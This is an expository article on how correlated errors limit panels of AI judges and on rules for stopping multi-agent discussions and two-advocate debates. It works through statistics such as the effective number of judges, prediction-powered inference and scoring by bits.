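Agreement rises from left to right, although neither judge becomes more accurate. A rule that stops when the judges agree would therefore stop soonest for the judges whose agreement is the weakest evidence that they are right.

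### The effective number of judges

For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the average error of *n* judges has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average error of *m* independent judges has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

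Nine judges whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.3 count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent judges. Adding eleven more such judges would raise this only to about 3.0, and no number of them could raise it above 1/*r*, or about 3.3.

### Condorcet's result and its reverse

The case for large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. If judges vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Accuracy instead approaches zero if each judge is right less than half the time.

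With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, about 61 vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A majority takes 51 votes, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right 45% of the time, about 45 vote correctly on average, and the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

Shared errors can defeat a large panel even if its members are usually right. Suppose that 10% of cases contain a trap that fools every judge, and that on all other cases each judge is right 80% of the time, independently of the rest:

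| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 9 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts that are right | 72% | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | – | 19% | 45% | Nearly all |

The majority can never be right more than 90% of the time. Unanimous verdicts also become less reliable as the panel grows, because nine independent judges seldom all agree on an ordinary case but always agree on a trap. If an organiser accepts only unanimous verdicts, a smaller share of them would be wrong with three of these judges than with nine.

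The correlation between the judges' errors in this example is about 0.29, so an average of all nine judges is as precise as an average of 2.7 independent ones. This effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The majority of the nine judges is right 88% of the time, compared with 81% for three independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

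*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

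Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since people also choose tempting wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design also shared errors more often. But more accurate models shared more of their errors even after the researchers allowed for these factors. Better models may therefore make a panel more accurate but its remaining mistakes harder to notice.

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This judge marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It underrated stronger models because it could not give them credit for questions it had got wrong.

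*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how shared errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

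The panel's majority was right 72% of the time. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, it was right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than divided ones, since the panel was wrong on 37% of the pairs where the models disagreed. The models often made the same type of mistake, seeing a contradiction where most people saw none.

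Two later measurements used other tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and instructions, making them equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were each given two sets of instructions, and the resulting ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

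Because of these correlations, a stopping rule that treats every vote as a new observation can overstate the precision of the results. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs from one category of questions and tested whether the ten judges favoured the better responses. A test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test that counted each pair once did so in 52%. Organisers can avoid this problem by averaging the votes on each item before they run a sequential test.

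### AI judges of safety research

Asking one judge repeatedly is the extreme case of a panel with shared errors. It would probably not help with the task in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by an AI model. The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. Most of the others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Human researchers scored an estimated 77%.

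A judge can score 60% in two ways. If Fable 5 had a 60% chance of being right each time it judged a pair, the majority of 101 answers per pair would be right 98% of the time. If it were always right on 60% of the pairs and always wrong on the others, the majority of even a thousand answers per pair would still score 60%.

The pattern of errors suggests that many would persist under repeated voting. The researchers told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Condorcet's result then works in reverse, and repeated votes on those pairs would tend to lower the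 score.

Changing what the judge sees looks more promising than asking again. When the researchers removed the original question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though that is only about three pairs. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, so they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel this bias. More reasoning also raised Fable 5's score, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, but it did not consistently help the other models.

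Newer models were not necessarily better judges. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, mostly because there were only 92 pairs, so asking the models more often about the same pairs would not reduce it much.

### Choosing judges who make different mistakes

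Organisers often try to make a panel more varied by changing the judges' instructions. In Kohli's experiment, new wording, a different order of options and more random variation in the answers left the effective number of judges between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. New instructions can correct a known bias, as in the safety test, but they don't reliably turn one model into several independent judges.

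Using models from different companies helps in some cases. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Kohli's three most similar pairs of judges all came from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family also lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9.

Mixing strong and weak models made a larger difference in Hossain and colleagues' experiments. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the six leading models. But the three leading models from different companies did better than both, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel scored higher, with 71.3%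 against 68%. Organisers therefore shouldn't maximise the effective number for its own sake, because weak judges can add independent votes that are often wrong.

The average correlation can also hide a group of judges who share the same errors. Suppose four of nine judges always prefer the longer response. When the longer response is worse, the majority will be wrong if even one of the other five judges errs. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

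More sophisticated ways of counting votes recover little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using a statistical model of each judge's errors. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. On three of the four tasks, the best single judge beat every method. But in *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge. An organiser can find out whether a panel will beat its best judge only by testing the judges on cases with known answers.

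### Cases with known answers

The organiser can mix these cases into the ordinary work and record which judges get each one wrong. This shows how accurate the judges are and how correlated their errors are. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 cases.

The known cases should include some that the judges find easy. Errors are more common where the AI judges disagree, but sending people only those items would miss unanimous errors. In Kohli's experiment, this approach would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors and missed the other 29. Checking a large enough random sample of unanimous verdicts would reveal that such errors exist. If 100 checks find no mistakes, the true error rate among unanimous verdicts could still be about 3%.

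### Combining many AI judgments with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human judgments to correct the average of a much larger number of AI judgments. Suppose that a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers people would find acceptable. An AI judge gives verdicts *f* on *N* answers, scored 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. For a separate random sample of *n* answers, the company collects both an AI verdict *f* and a human verdict *y*. The estimate is

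(average of *f* over the *N* answers) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n* answers).

The second term corrects for the AI judge's estimated bias. For example, if the AI judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers, the uncorrected estimate is 80%. In the sample of 200, it accepts 160, but people reject 26 of those and accept 6 that it rejected. People accept 140 in total, so the average difference between human and AI judgments is −20/200, or −10 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 70%.

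The variance of the estimate also has two parts:

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*.

Here Var(*f*) is 0.16 and Var(*y* − *f*) is 0.15, which gives a 95% margin of error of 5.4 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 6.4 points. Without the 10,000 AI verdicts, the company would need about 274 human verdicts to match the combined estimate, or 74 more. If the AI judge were much worse, the correction could be so noisy that the combined estimate was less precise than the human verdicts alone. Multiplying every *f* in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1 reduces this risk. With the best weight, about 0.67, the margin in the example falls to 5.1 points.

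Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

#### Where to spend the next dollar

The variance formula also shows which kind of judgment to buy next. If a human judgment costs *h* and an AI judgment costs *a*, the company should buy the human one when

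Var(*y* − *f*) / (*n*²*h*) > Var(*f*) / (*N*²*a*).

Each side is approximately the reduction in variance per dollar. Suppose a human verdict costs $5, including the AI verdict that goes with it, and an AI verdict alone costs one cent. Spending $5 on one more human verdict would reduce the variance about five times as much as spending it on 500 more AI verdicts. If the company had only 1,000 AI verdicts instead of 10,000, the 500 AI verdicts would reduce the variance about 14 times as much as the human verdict. The two purchases are equally good when there is one human verdict for every 23 AI verdicts.

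The company can stop buying either kind of judgment when the margin of error is small enough for its decision. If it checks the margin repeatedly, it needs an anytime-valid version of the interval, as in the auditing method of Gao and colleagues. More AI judges per answer help only if they reduce the disagreement with people, and judges that share the first judge's errors will hardly reduce that disagreement.

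### Human labels contain errors too

Prediction-powered inference converges on the average human verdict, which may be wrong. Human judges can also share errors, although perhaps less often than AI models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

A single human opinion may be a poor answer key for difficult work. In the *TASTE* study, ten researchers rated 135 proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Their preferences matched those of researchers outside their pair only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. For preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues built the test from strong preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

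Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. In 17% of the cases the researchers discussed, one of them had misread the proposal. In other cases, they disagreed about how well a technique would work or how much importance and novelty should count. Careful rereading can fix the misreadings, but more labels won't settle a disagreement about values. On the LessWrong page for *TASTE*, a reader objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the models had used little reasoning and no web search.

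Errors in the labels also affect the AI judges' scores. If two researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87% on the test, and Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. If the researchers share some of their mistakes, they are less accurate than this calculation suggests, and their agreement rate isn't enough to calculate how much less.

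## When should AI judges stop discussing a case?

In an AI panel discussion, several AI models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although nobody assigns the models a side to defend. Most systems run for a fixed number of rounds, often between two and five. A stopping rule can save money on easy cases, but it also has to handle cases where discussion makes the verdict worse.

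### Accuracy by round

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran panels of seven copies of the same model for up to ten rounds. The table shows how often panels of Gemini 2.0 Flash reached the right verdict.

| Task | Vote without discussion | Three rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of sports statements (BIG-Bench) | 81.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
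| Better of two responses (JudgeBench) | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| Better at following instructions (LLMBar) | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| True answer among three (TruthfulQA) | 72.0% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Better response about an image (MLLM-Judge) | 68.0% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Better response about an image (JudgeAnything) | 83.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% |

Ten rounds of discussion beat the vote on every task, and on four of the six tasks most of the gain came in the first three rounds. The gains are small compared with the standard errors, which are at least 2 percentage points for each figure.

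Other models benefited less. Across 22 combinations of model and task, discussion did better than a vote in 15, worse in six and the same in one. The largest loss was on the sports statements, where panels of Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% by vote and 74.0% after discussion. Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that discussion beats voting and that accuracy rises in every round. The proof assumes, among other things, that at least one judge starts with the right understanding of the task and that the judges' answers are independent once that understanding is fixed. The six losses suggest that such assumptions often fail for copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

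Panels of different models can gain more from discussion. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies discussed questions for four rounds. The results imply that accuracy rose from about 60% in the first round to 72% in the last on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It rose from 80% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and stayed at 96% on the easier ARC-Challenge.

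Speaking order also affects the result. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one stronger model on a panel with two copies of a weaker one and had them speak in turn for four rounds. When the two sides started with different answers and the panel adopted one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last, compared with 62.3% for the stronger model alone.

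Stopping once a majority agrees would not reveal this problem, because 99.9% of the discussions ended with a majority. Organisers can avoid the problem by having all the models write at the same time, as Hu and colleagues did. In a pilot test by Xu and colleagues, agreement and accuracy had both largely levelled off by the fourth round.

### Stopping when the number of correct judges settles

Hu and colleagues designed their stopping rule for a batch of cases. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right in each case. They fit a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to these counts, which can have one peak for cases that most judges get right and another for cases that most get wrong. The fitted mixture gives a distribution of the judges' chance of being right.

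The rule compares this distribution with the one from the previous round using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose judges had less than an even chance of being right in 40% of cases in one round and 33% in the next. If the cumulative distributions differ by no more than this at any other point, the distance is 0.07. The discussion stops once the distance has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, since a low distance in a single round may be temporary. On JudgeAnything, the distance for Gemini fell below 0.05 by the third round, rose again and settled only from the sixth.

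The rule stopped the discussion after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most 1.03 percentage points lower than after ten. But this comparison doesn't show whether the discussion helped. For Llama on the sports statements, the rule stopped after seven rounds with 73.7% accuracy, which was close to the ten-round result but 8 points lower than if the panel had voted at the start.

The rule also did not save rounds compared with a short fixed limit. With Gemini, it took four to eight rounds and was at most 0.6 points more accurate than a three-round limit. Hu and colleagues write that their rule uses fewer rounds than the three-round limit, but their own figures show that it uses more.

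Results can also be stable but wrong. On JudgeBench, most panels had either seven correct judges or none by the second round. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, as with Scheibe's measure for expert surveys.

The rule cannot decide when to stop discussing a single new case, because it needs a batch of cases and the right answer to each. An organiser could use it on cases with known answers to choose a number of rounds for similar new cases. But with those answers, the organiser could instead measure accuracy directly after each round and choose the number of rounds with the highest accuracy. For Llama and the sports statements, the best choice would be no discussion.

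### A sequential test of the panel's agreement

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, proposes a stopping rule that works on one case at a time. After each round, a separate judge model reads the panel's answers and rates their agreement from 0 to 1. The score then goes into Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares the hypothesis that the panel has converged with the hypothesis that it has not, adding up evidence until the total crosses one of two limits.

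The test needs to know which scores to expect under each hypothesis. In one of Morandi's simulations, scores follow a beta distribution with an average of 0.67 if the panel has converged and another with an average of 0.37 if it has not. A score of *s* then changes the total by

−0.58 + 2.5 ln *s* − 3 ln(1 − *s*).

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. If the judge gives the first round a score of 0.85, the running total changes by −0.58 − 0.41 + 5.69, or about 4.7, so the discussion ends after one round. A score of 0.60 adds 0.9, so four such rounds would be needed to reach the upper limit. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.9, which ends the discussion without consensus. The organiser can then pass the case to a person or a stronger model.

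Morandi tested the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 questions from MMLU. The models could discuss each question for up to eight rounds. Morandi used 40 other questions from each set to learn which scores were typical when the panel's answer was right and when it was wrong.

| | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls per question | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls per question |
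|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K, the sequential test cut the number of calls from 15 to about four. But a vote took three calls and was as accurate as the full discussion. The sequential test nearly always stopped after one round, so it amounted to a vote plus one call to the judge. Its accuracy was 2 points lower, a difference of four questions that may be due to chance. None of the differences in accuracy within either set is statistically significant.

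On MMLU, the test reached the cap on 99.5% of the questions and used twice as many calls as five full rounds. The models usually agreed with each other, both when they were right and when they were wrong. In the calibration questions, the average score was 0.93 when the panel was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, so the score could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Morandi considers detecting such failures a main benefit of the method. An organiser can detect them from the calibration questions alone, before running eight rounds on every new case.

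The calibration is weak. If errors were as rare among the 40 calibration questions as in the main test, the panel got at most one or two GSM8K questions wrong and perhaps two or three on MMLU, which is too few to learn what agreement on a wrong answer looks like. In one GSM8K case, all three models correctly calculated that there were 18 children in a park, and the judge gave a score of 1.00. This added 267 to the total, about 90 times the limit. If the models had agreed on a wrong answer and received the same score, it would have added just as much.

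The SPRT also assumes that the scores are independent, which is unlikely when the models have read each other's answers. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.6 between successive scores, the error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%, above the 5% limit.

Morandi also simulated a rule that stops when the score changes by no more than 0.05 between rounds, and found it no better than chance at detecting convergence. This is weak evidence about real discussions, because the simulation drew every score independently from the same distribution, so two similar scores in a row were mostly a coincidence.

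### Accepting a verdict or passing it to a person

Under the rule proposed by Wang and colleagues, a person decides the case if the panel's answer still isn't reliable enough after the last round.

Each model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the rule averages these across the panel. It then describes the discussion by two numbers, the probability of the leading answer and its lead over the second. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 most similar discussions among past cases with known answers, and calculates how often the panel was right at the same stage. It subtracts one allowance from this share for differences between the cases and another for chance. The highest result across the three group sizes is used as a lower bound on the reliability of the new answer.

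With 512 past cases, the allowance for chance is

√(ln 400 / (2 × 512)) ≈ 0.076.

The 400 is four rounds times three group sizes, divided by a 3% chance that the bounds fail. If the panel was right in 97% of the similar cases and the allowance for differences is 3 points, the lower bound is 97 − 3 − 7.6, or about 86%.

The organiser sets an error budget in advance, which is the share of all cases where the system may act on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues reserve 3 percentage points of it for failed bounds and 2 for information lost by reducing a discussion to two numbers. The rest is the risk they accept in each case. With a budget of 22%, that risk is 17%, so the system accepts any answer whose probability of being correct has a lower bound of at least 83%.

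| Task | Error budget | Errors if the panel decides every case | Cases the panel decided | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogiQA) | 31% | 24% | 28% | 89% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 38% | 16% | 71% | 94% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 22% | 5% | 76% | 97% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 33% | 8% | 84% | 96% |

The system was good at finding the cases that it could safely decide, but the guarantee contributed little to this. Every budget in the table is larger than the error rate of a panel that decides every case, so the organiser could have stayed within the budget without any rule. A budget of 10% would have been more useful, but the system would never have acted, because it would have needed a lower bound of 95%, and even 512 correct answers out of 512 give only 92.4%. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how similar the past cases are,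 which the researchers can test but not prove.

Simpler rules performed about as well. When Wang and colleagues tuned an ordinary confidence threshold so that the panel decided the same share of cases, the accuracy of its decisions differed by less than half a point. A more complex learned rule came within 1.6 points. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that their method's advantage is turning a stated error budget into a threshold before the system goes into use.

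### Choosing the answer after stopping

A panel that stops at a good moment can still return the wrong answer if it chooses poorly among those proposed. Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a moderator model to decide both when to stop and what to answer. Two other models discuss a question for up to five rounds. After each round, the moderator reads their latest answers and either asks for another round or gives a final answer. Training rewarded it for stopping when at least one of the two models had the right answer, for continuing when neither did, and for getting the final answer right. Once trained, the moderator needs no answer key.

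The researchers also tested the two skills separately. In one version, the moderator decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer. In another, the discussion always lasted three rounds and the moderator only chose the answer. All the models in this test were versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| | MMLU | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained moderator | 61.6% | 68.8% |
| Trained, stopping only | 62.4% | 66.2% |
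| Trained, choosing only | 63.6% | 62.0% |
| Trained, both | 67.2% | 72.0% |

Neither skill helped much on its own. This may be partly because a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two models. But a version that stopped the same way and had an untrained judge choose the answer did about as badly.

Longer discussions are of little use if the panel can't recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it. With the untrained moderator, the right answer came up in 385 of the 500 MMLU discussions, but the moderator chose a different one in 77 of those, leaving 308 correct verdicts. With the trained moderator, the right answer came up in only 351 discussions, partly because many ended earlier, but the moderator missed it in just 15 and so returned 336 correct verdicts.

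The benefit varies by model. When the team used Qwen 2.5 7B instead, the trained moderator scored 69.8% on MMLU, below the untrained one's 70.6%. The method also has no error guarantee.

### Stopping when the votes are concentrated

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, propose a rule that needs only the current votes. It measures their spread with Shannon entropy:

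*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of the panel that supports each answer. *H* is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.97 if five judges split 3–2. The discussion stops when *H* falls below

*H*max × (1 − *e*^(−0.14*n*)),

where *n* is the number of judges and *H*max is the entropy if support were spread evenly over all the possible answers. For four options *H*max is 2, so the threshold for five judges is 1.01 and a 3–2 split ends the discussion.

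The researchers chose the constant 0.14 because it gave the best average accuracy on 100 four-option questions. It has very different effects when the number of options changes. The table shows the closest vote at which the formula allows a panel to stop:

| Judges | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| 5 | 5–0 | 3–2 | 2–2–1 |
| 7 | 6–1 | 4–3 | 2–2–2–1 |

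Five judges have to be unanimous to stop on a yes-or-no question, but on a question with ten options they can stop with two answers tied for first place. Entropy also doesn't measure how far ahead the leading answer is. With seven judges and four options, a 4–3 vote ends the discussion but a 4–2–1 vote does not, even though the leading answer is ahead by two votes instead of one.

This probably explains much of the rule's token savings. On ten-option questions, panels of seven used 29% fewer tokens with Llama 3.1 8B and 34% fewer with Phi-4-mini than under a rule that requires a majority. Accuracy was 0.6 and 1.8 points higher, respectively, a very small difference on a test of 100 questions. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, where the entropy rule is stricter than a majority, the Llama panels used 24% more tokens.

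Sometimes a single model did better than a panel. On questions about legal contracts, one Llama model was right 68.8% of the time and used 272 tokens per question, while seven copies of it with the entropy rule were right 66.6% of the time and used 1,665 tokens per question.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Known answers needed | Works on a single new case | Error guarantee | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
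| Batch stability (Hu and colleagues) | For every case in the batch | No | None | 2–8 rounds instead of 10 |
| Sequential test (Morandi) | For calibration | Yes | Only if scores are independent and well calibrated | 4 calls instead of 15 on GSM8K, but 32 instead of 15 on MMLU |
| Act or defer (Wang and colleagues) | For hundreds or thousands of past cases | Yes | Only if past cases are similar enough | 1.8–3.5 rounds instead of 4 on the four main tasks |
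| Trained moderator (Meta-Moderator) | For training | Yes | None | Fewer rounds than an untrained moderator |
| Vote entropy (Bilgin and colleagues) | For choosing the constant | Yes | None | About 30% fewer tokens than a majority rule on ten-option questions |

The savings are not comparable because each team measured them against a different alternative. A vote without discussion is the hardest alternative to beat, since it requires less computation than any discussion, and Morandi's sequential test did not beat it. The act-or-defer rule is the most useful of the five when mistakes have serious consequences and people are available to take the difficult cases, although a well-tuned confidence threshold may be enough.

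All five rules need known answers at some point, even if only to set a constant. Unlike most organisers of expert surveys, an organiser of AI judges can usually collect a few hundred cases with known answers and run the same panel on all of them. To find out what the discussion contributed, the organiser can also repeat each case without letting the judges see each other's answers, as Batra and colleagues did, though few panels of human experts would agree to this.

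### Lessons from expert panels

In both human and AI panels, agreement grows faster than accuracy, and most of the improvement comes early. A low cap on discussion is therefore sensible for AI judges too, as is collecting every judge's first answer before any of them sees another's. Collecting answers this way helps against both the first-speaker effect and the similar influence of a dominant expert.

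Unlike human experts, AI models don't get tired or drop out of a study, but their answers still converge, often on a mistake. A panel can therefore reach false agreement without fatigue or dropout, and measures that keep human experts motivated would not help AI judges.

AI judges also have fewer sources of new information between rounds than human experts do. Between two rounds of a Delphi study, an expert may read a new clinical trial or talk to a colleague. An AI judge receives only the other judges' answers, unless the organiser gives it a search tool or new documents. Another round is therefore more likely to help when the models differ in ability or have access to different evidence.

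A persistent split among AI judges means something different from one among human experts. Ten cardiologists who oppose a guideline may have good reasons that patients should hear about. When copies of one model split 4–3, the split may come only from randomness in how the model generates text, and publishing it would help nobody. The split is still a good reason to send the case to a person.

An organiser who wants to use a panel discussion could first record the judges' separate votes on a few hundred cases with known answers, then measure accuracy after each round of discussion. If accuracy is no higher after the third round than after the second, the cap should be two rounds. If no round is clearly more accurate than the separate votes, the judges should vote without discussion.

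## When should a judge end a debate between two advocates?

A debate between two advocates produces only one judgment, so there is no sample for a sequential test. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge instead decided after every round whether to end the debate or accept a small penalty to hear more.

The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. On each turn the judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each of the two answers.

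### A charge for every round

The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the charge for rounds, a judge who gave the right answer 100% scored 0, one who gave it 50% scored −1 and one who gave it 25% scored −2.

This score is measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss, so a judge who considers both answers equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. When the judge's confidence in one answer is *q*, the remaining uncertainty, *H*(*q*), is the Shannon entropy of the two probabilities, *q* and 1 − *q*. Bilgin and colleagues apply the same measure to a panel's votes.

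For a calibrated judge, the expected score from stopping now is −*H*(*q*), minus the penalties so far. Another round lowers the score by 0.05, so the judge should continue if that round is expected to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty.

A judge who is 80% confident has 0.72 bits of uncertainty left. Suppose the judge expects the next round to raise this confidence to 90% with probability two thirds, or lower it to 60% with probability one third. The round would reduce average uncertainty to 0.64 bits, a drop of nearly 0.09 bits, so the judge should hear it. If the round could only move the judge to 85% or 75%, with equal chances, it would reduce average uncertainty by about 0.01 bits, and the judge should stop.

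| Judge's confidence | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty (bits) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.045 |
| Most rounds that could repay their charge | 20 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

When the judge is more than about 99.4% confident, too little uncertainty remains for any further round to justify its charge. Below that level, another round may be worthwhile, depending on what the judge expects to hear. A judge who looks only one round ahead can stop too soon, because an accusation may be of little use until the other side has answered it.

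The logarithm discourages judges from overstating their confidence. A judge who is 80% sure but reports 95% has an expected score of −0.92 instead of −0.72, a loss equal to the penalty for four more rounds. But the penalty for each round was somewhat artificial, because Michael and colleagues paid the judges by the hour regardless of score and ranked them on a leaderboard by their average score. An organisation that used the rule for real decisions would have to derive the penalty from the cost of the judge's time and the cost of a wrong verdict.

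### What the judges gained from each round

In a study by Michael and colleagues, nineteen people served as judges and debaters, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions. The study also included consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| | Accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score |
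|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| Debate between AI models | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| AI consultant | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

The debates between people were the only ones that improved judges' scores by more than the penalty of 0.05 per round. In the other three conditions, judges would have scored better by declaring both answers equally likely at the start, which gives a score of −1.

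These judges were still right far more often than a coin toss, but they lost the benefit by being too confident when they were wrong. A judge who was right in 78% of the AI debates and always reported 78% confidence would have gained about 0.24 bits per debate, or 0.06 per round. The actual gain was close to zero because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. For example, assigning 95% probability to the wrong answer carries a penalty of 4.3 bits.

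GPT-4 also made poor use of extra rounds. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Human consultants offered plenty of new quotations but could leave out the ones that mattered. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts with human consultants, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Accuracy differed statistically significantly between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04), but not between the two AI conditions. The experiment had no fixed-length debates, so it cannot show whether letting judges choose when to stop made them more accurate.

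### Stopping too early

Some judges stopped before a debater could correct them. In human debates, 25% of mistaken verdicts came from judges who ended the debate after one round. Another 8% came from judges who switched sides and immediately stopped, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. In human consultancies, the figures were 8% and 4%.

The percentages for debates come from only about 24 mistakes, so they represent roughly six and two debates. They also don't measure how much stopping early raises the risk of a mistake. If judges also ended a quarter of their correct debates after one round, stopping early would not explain the errors.

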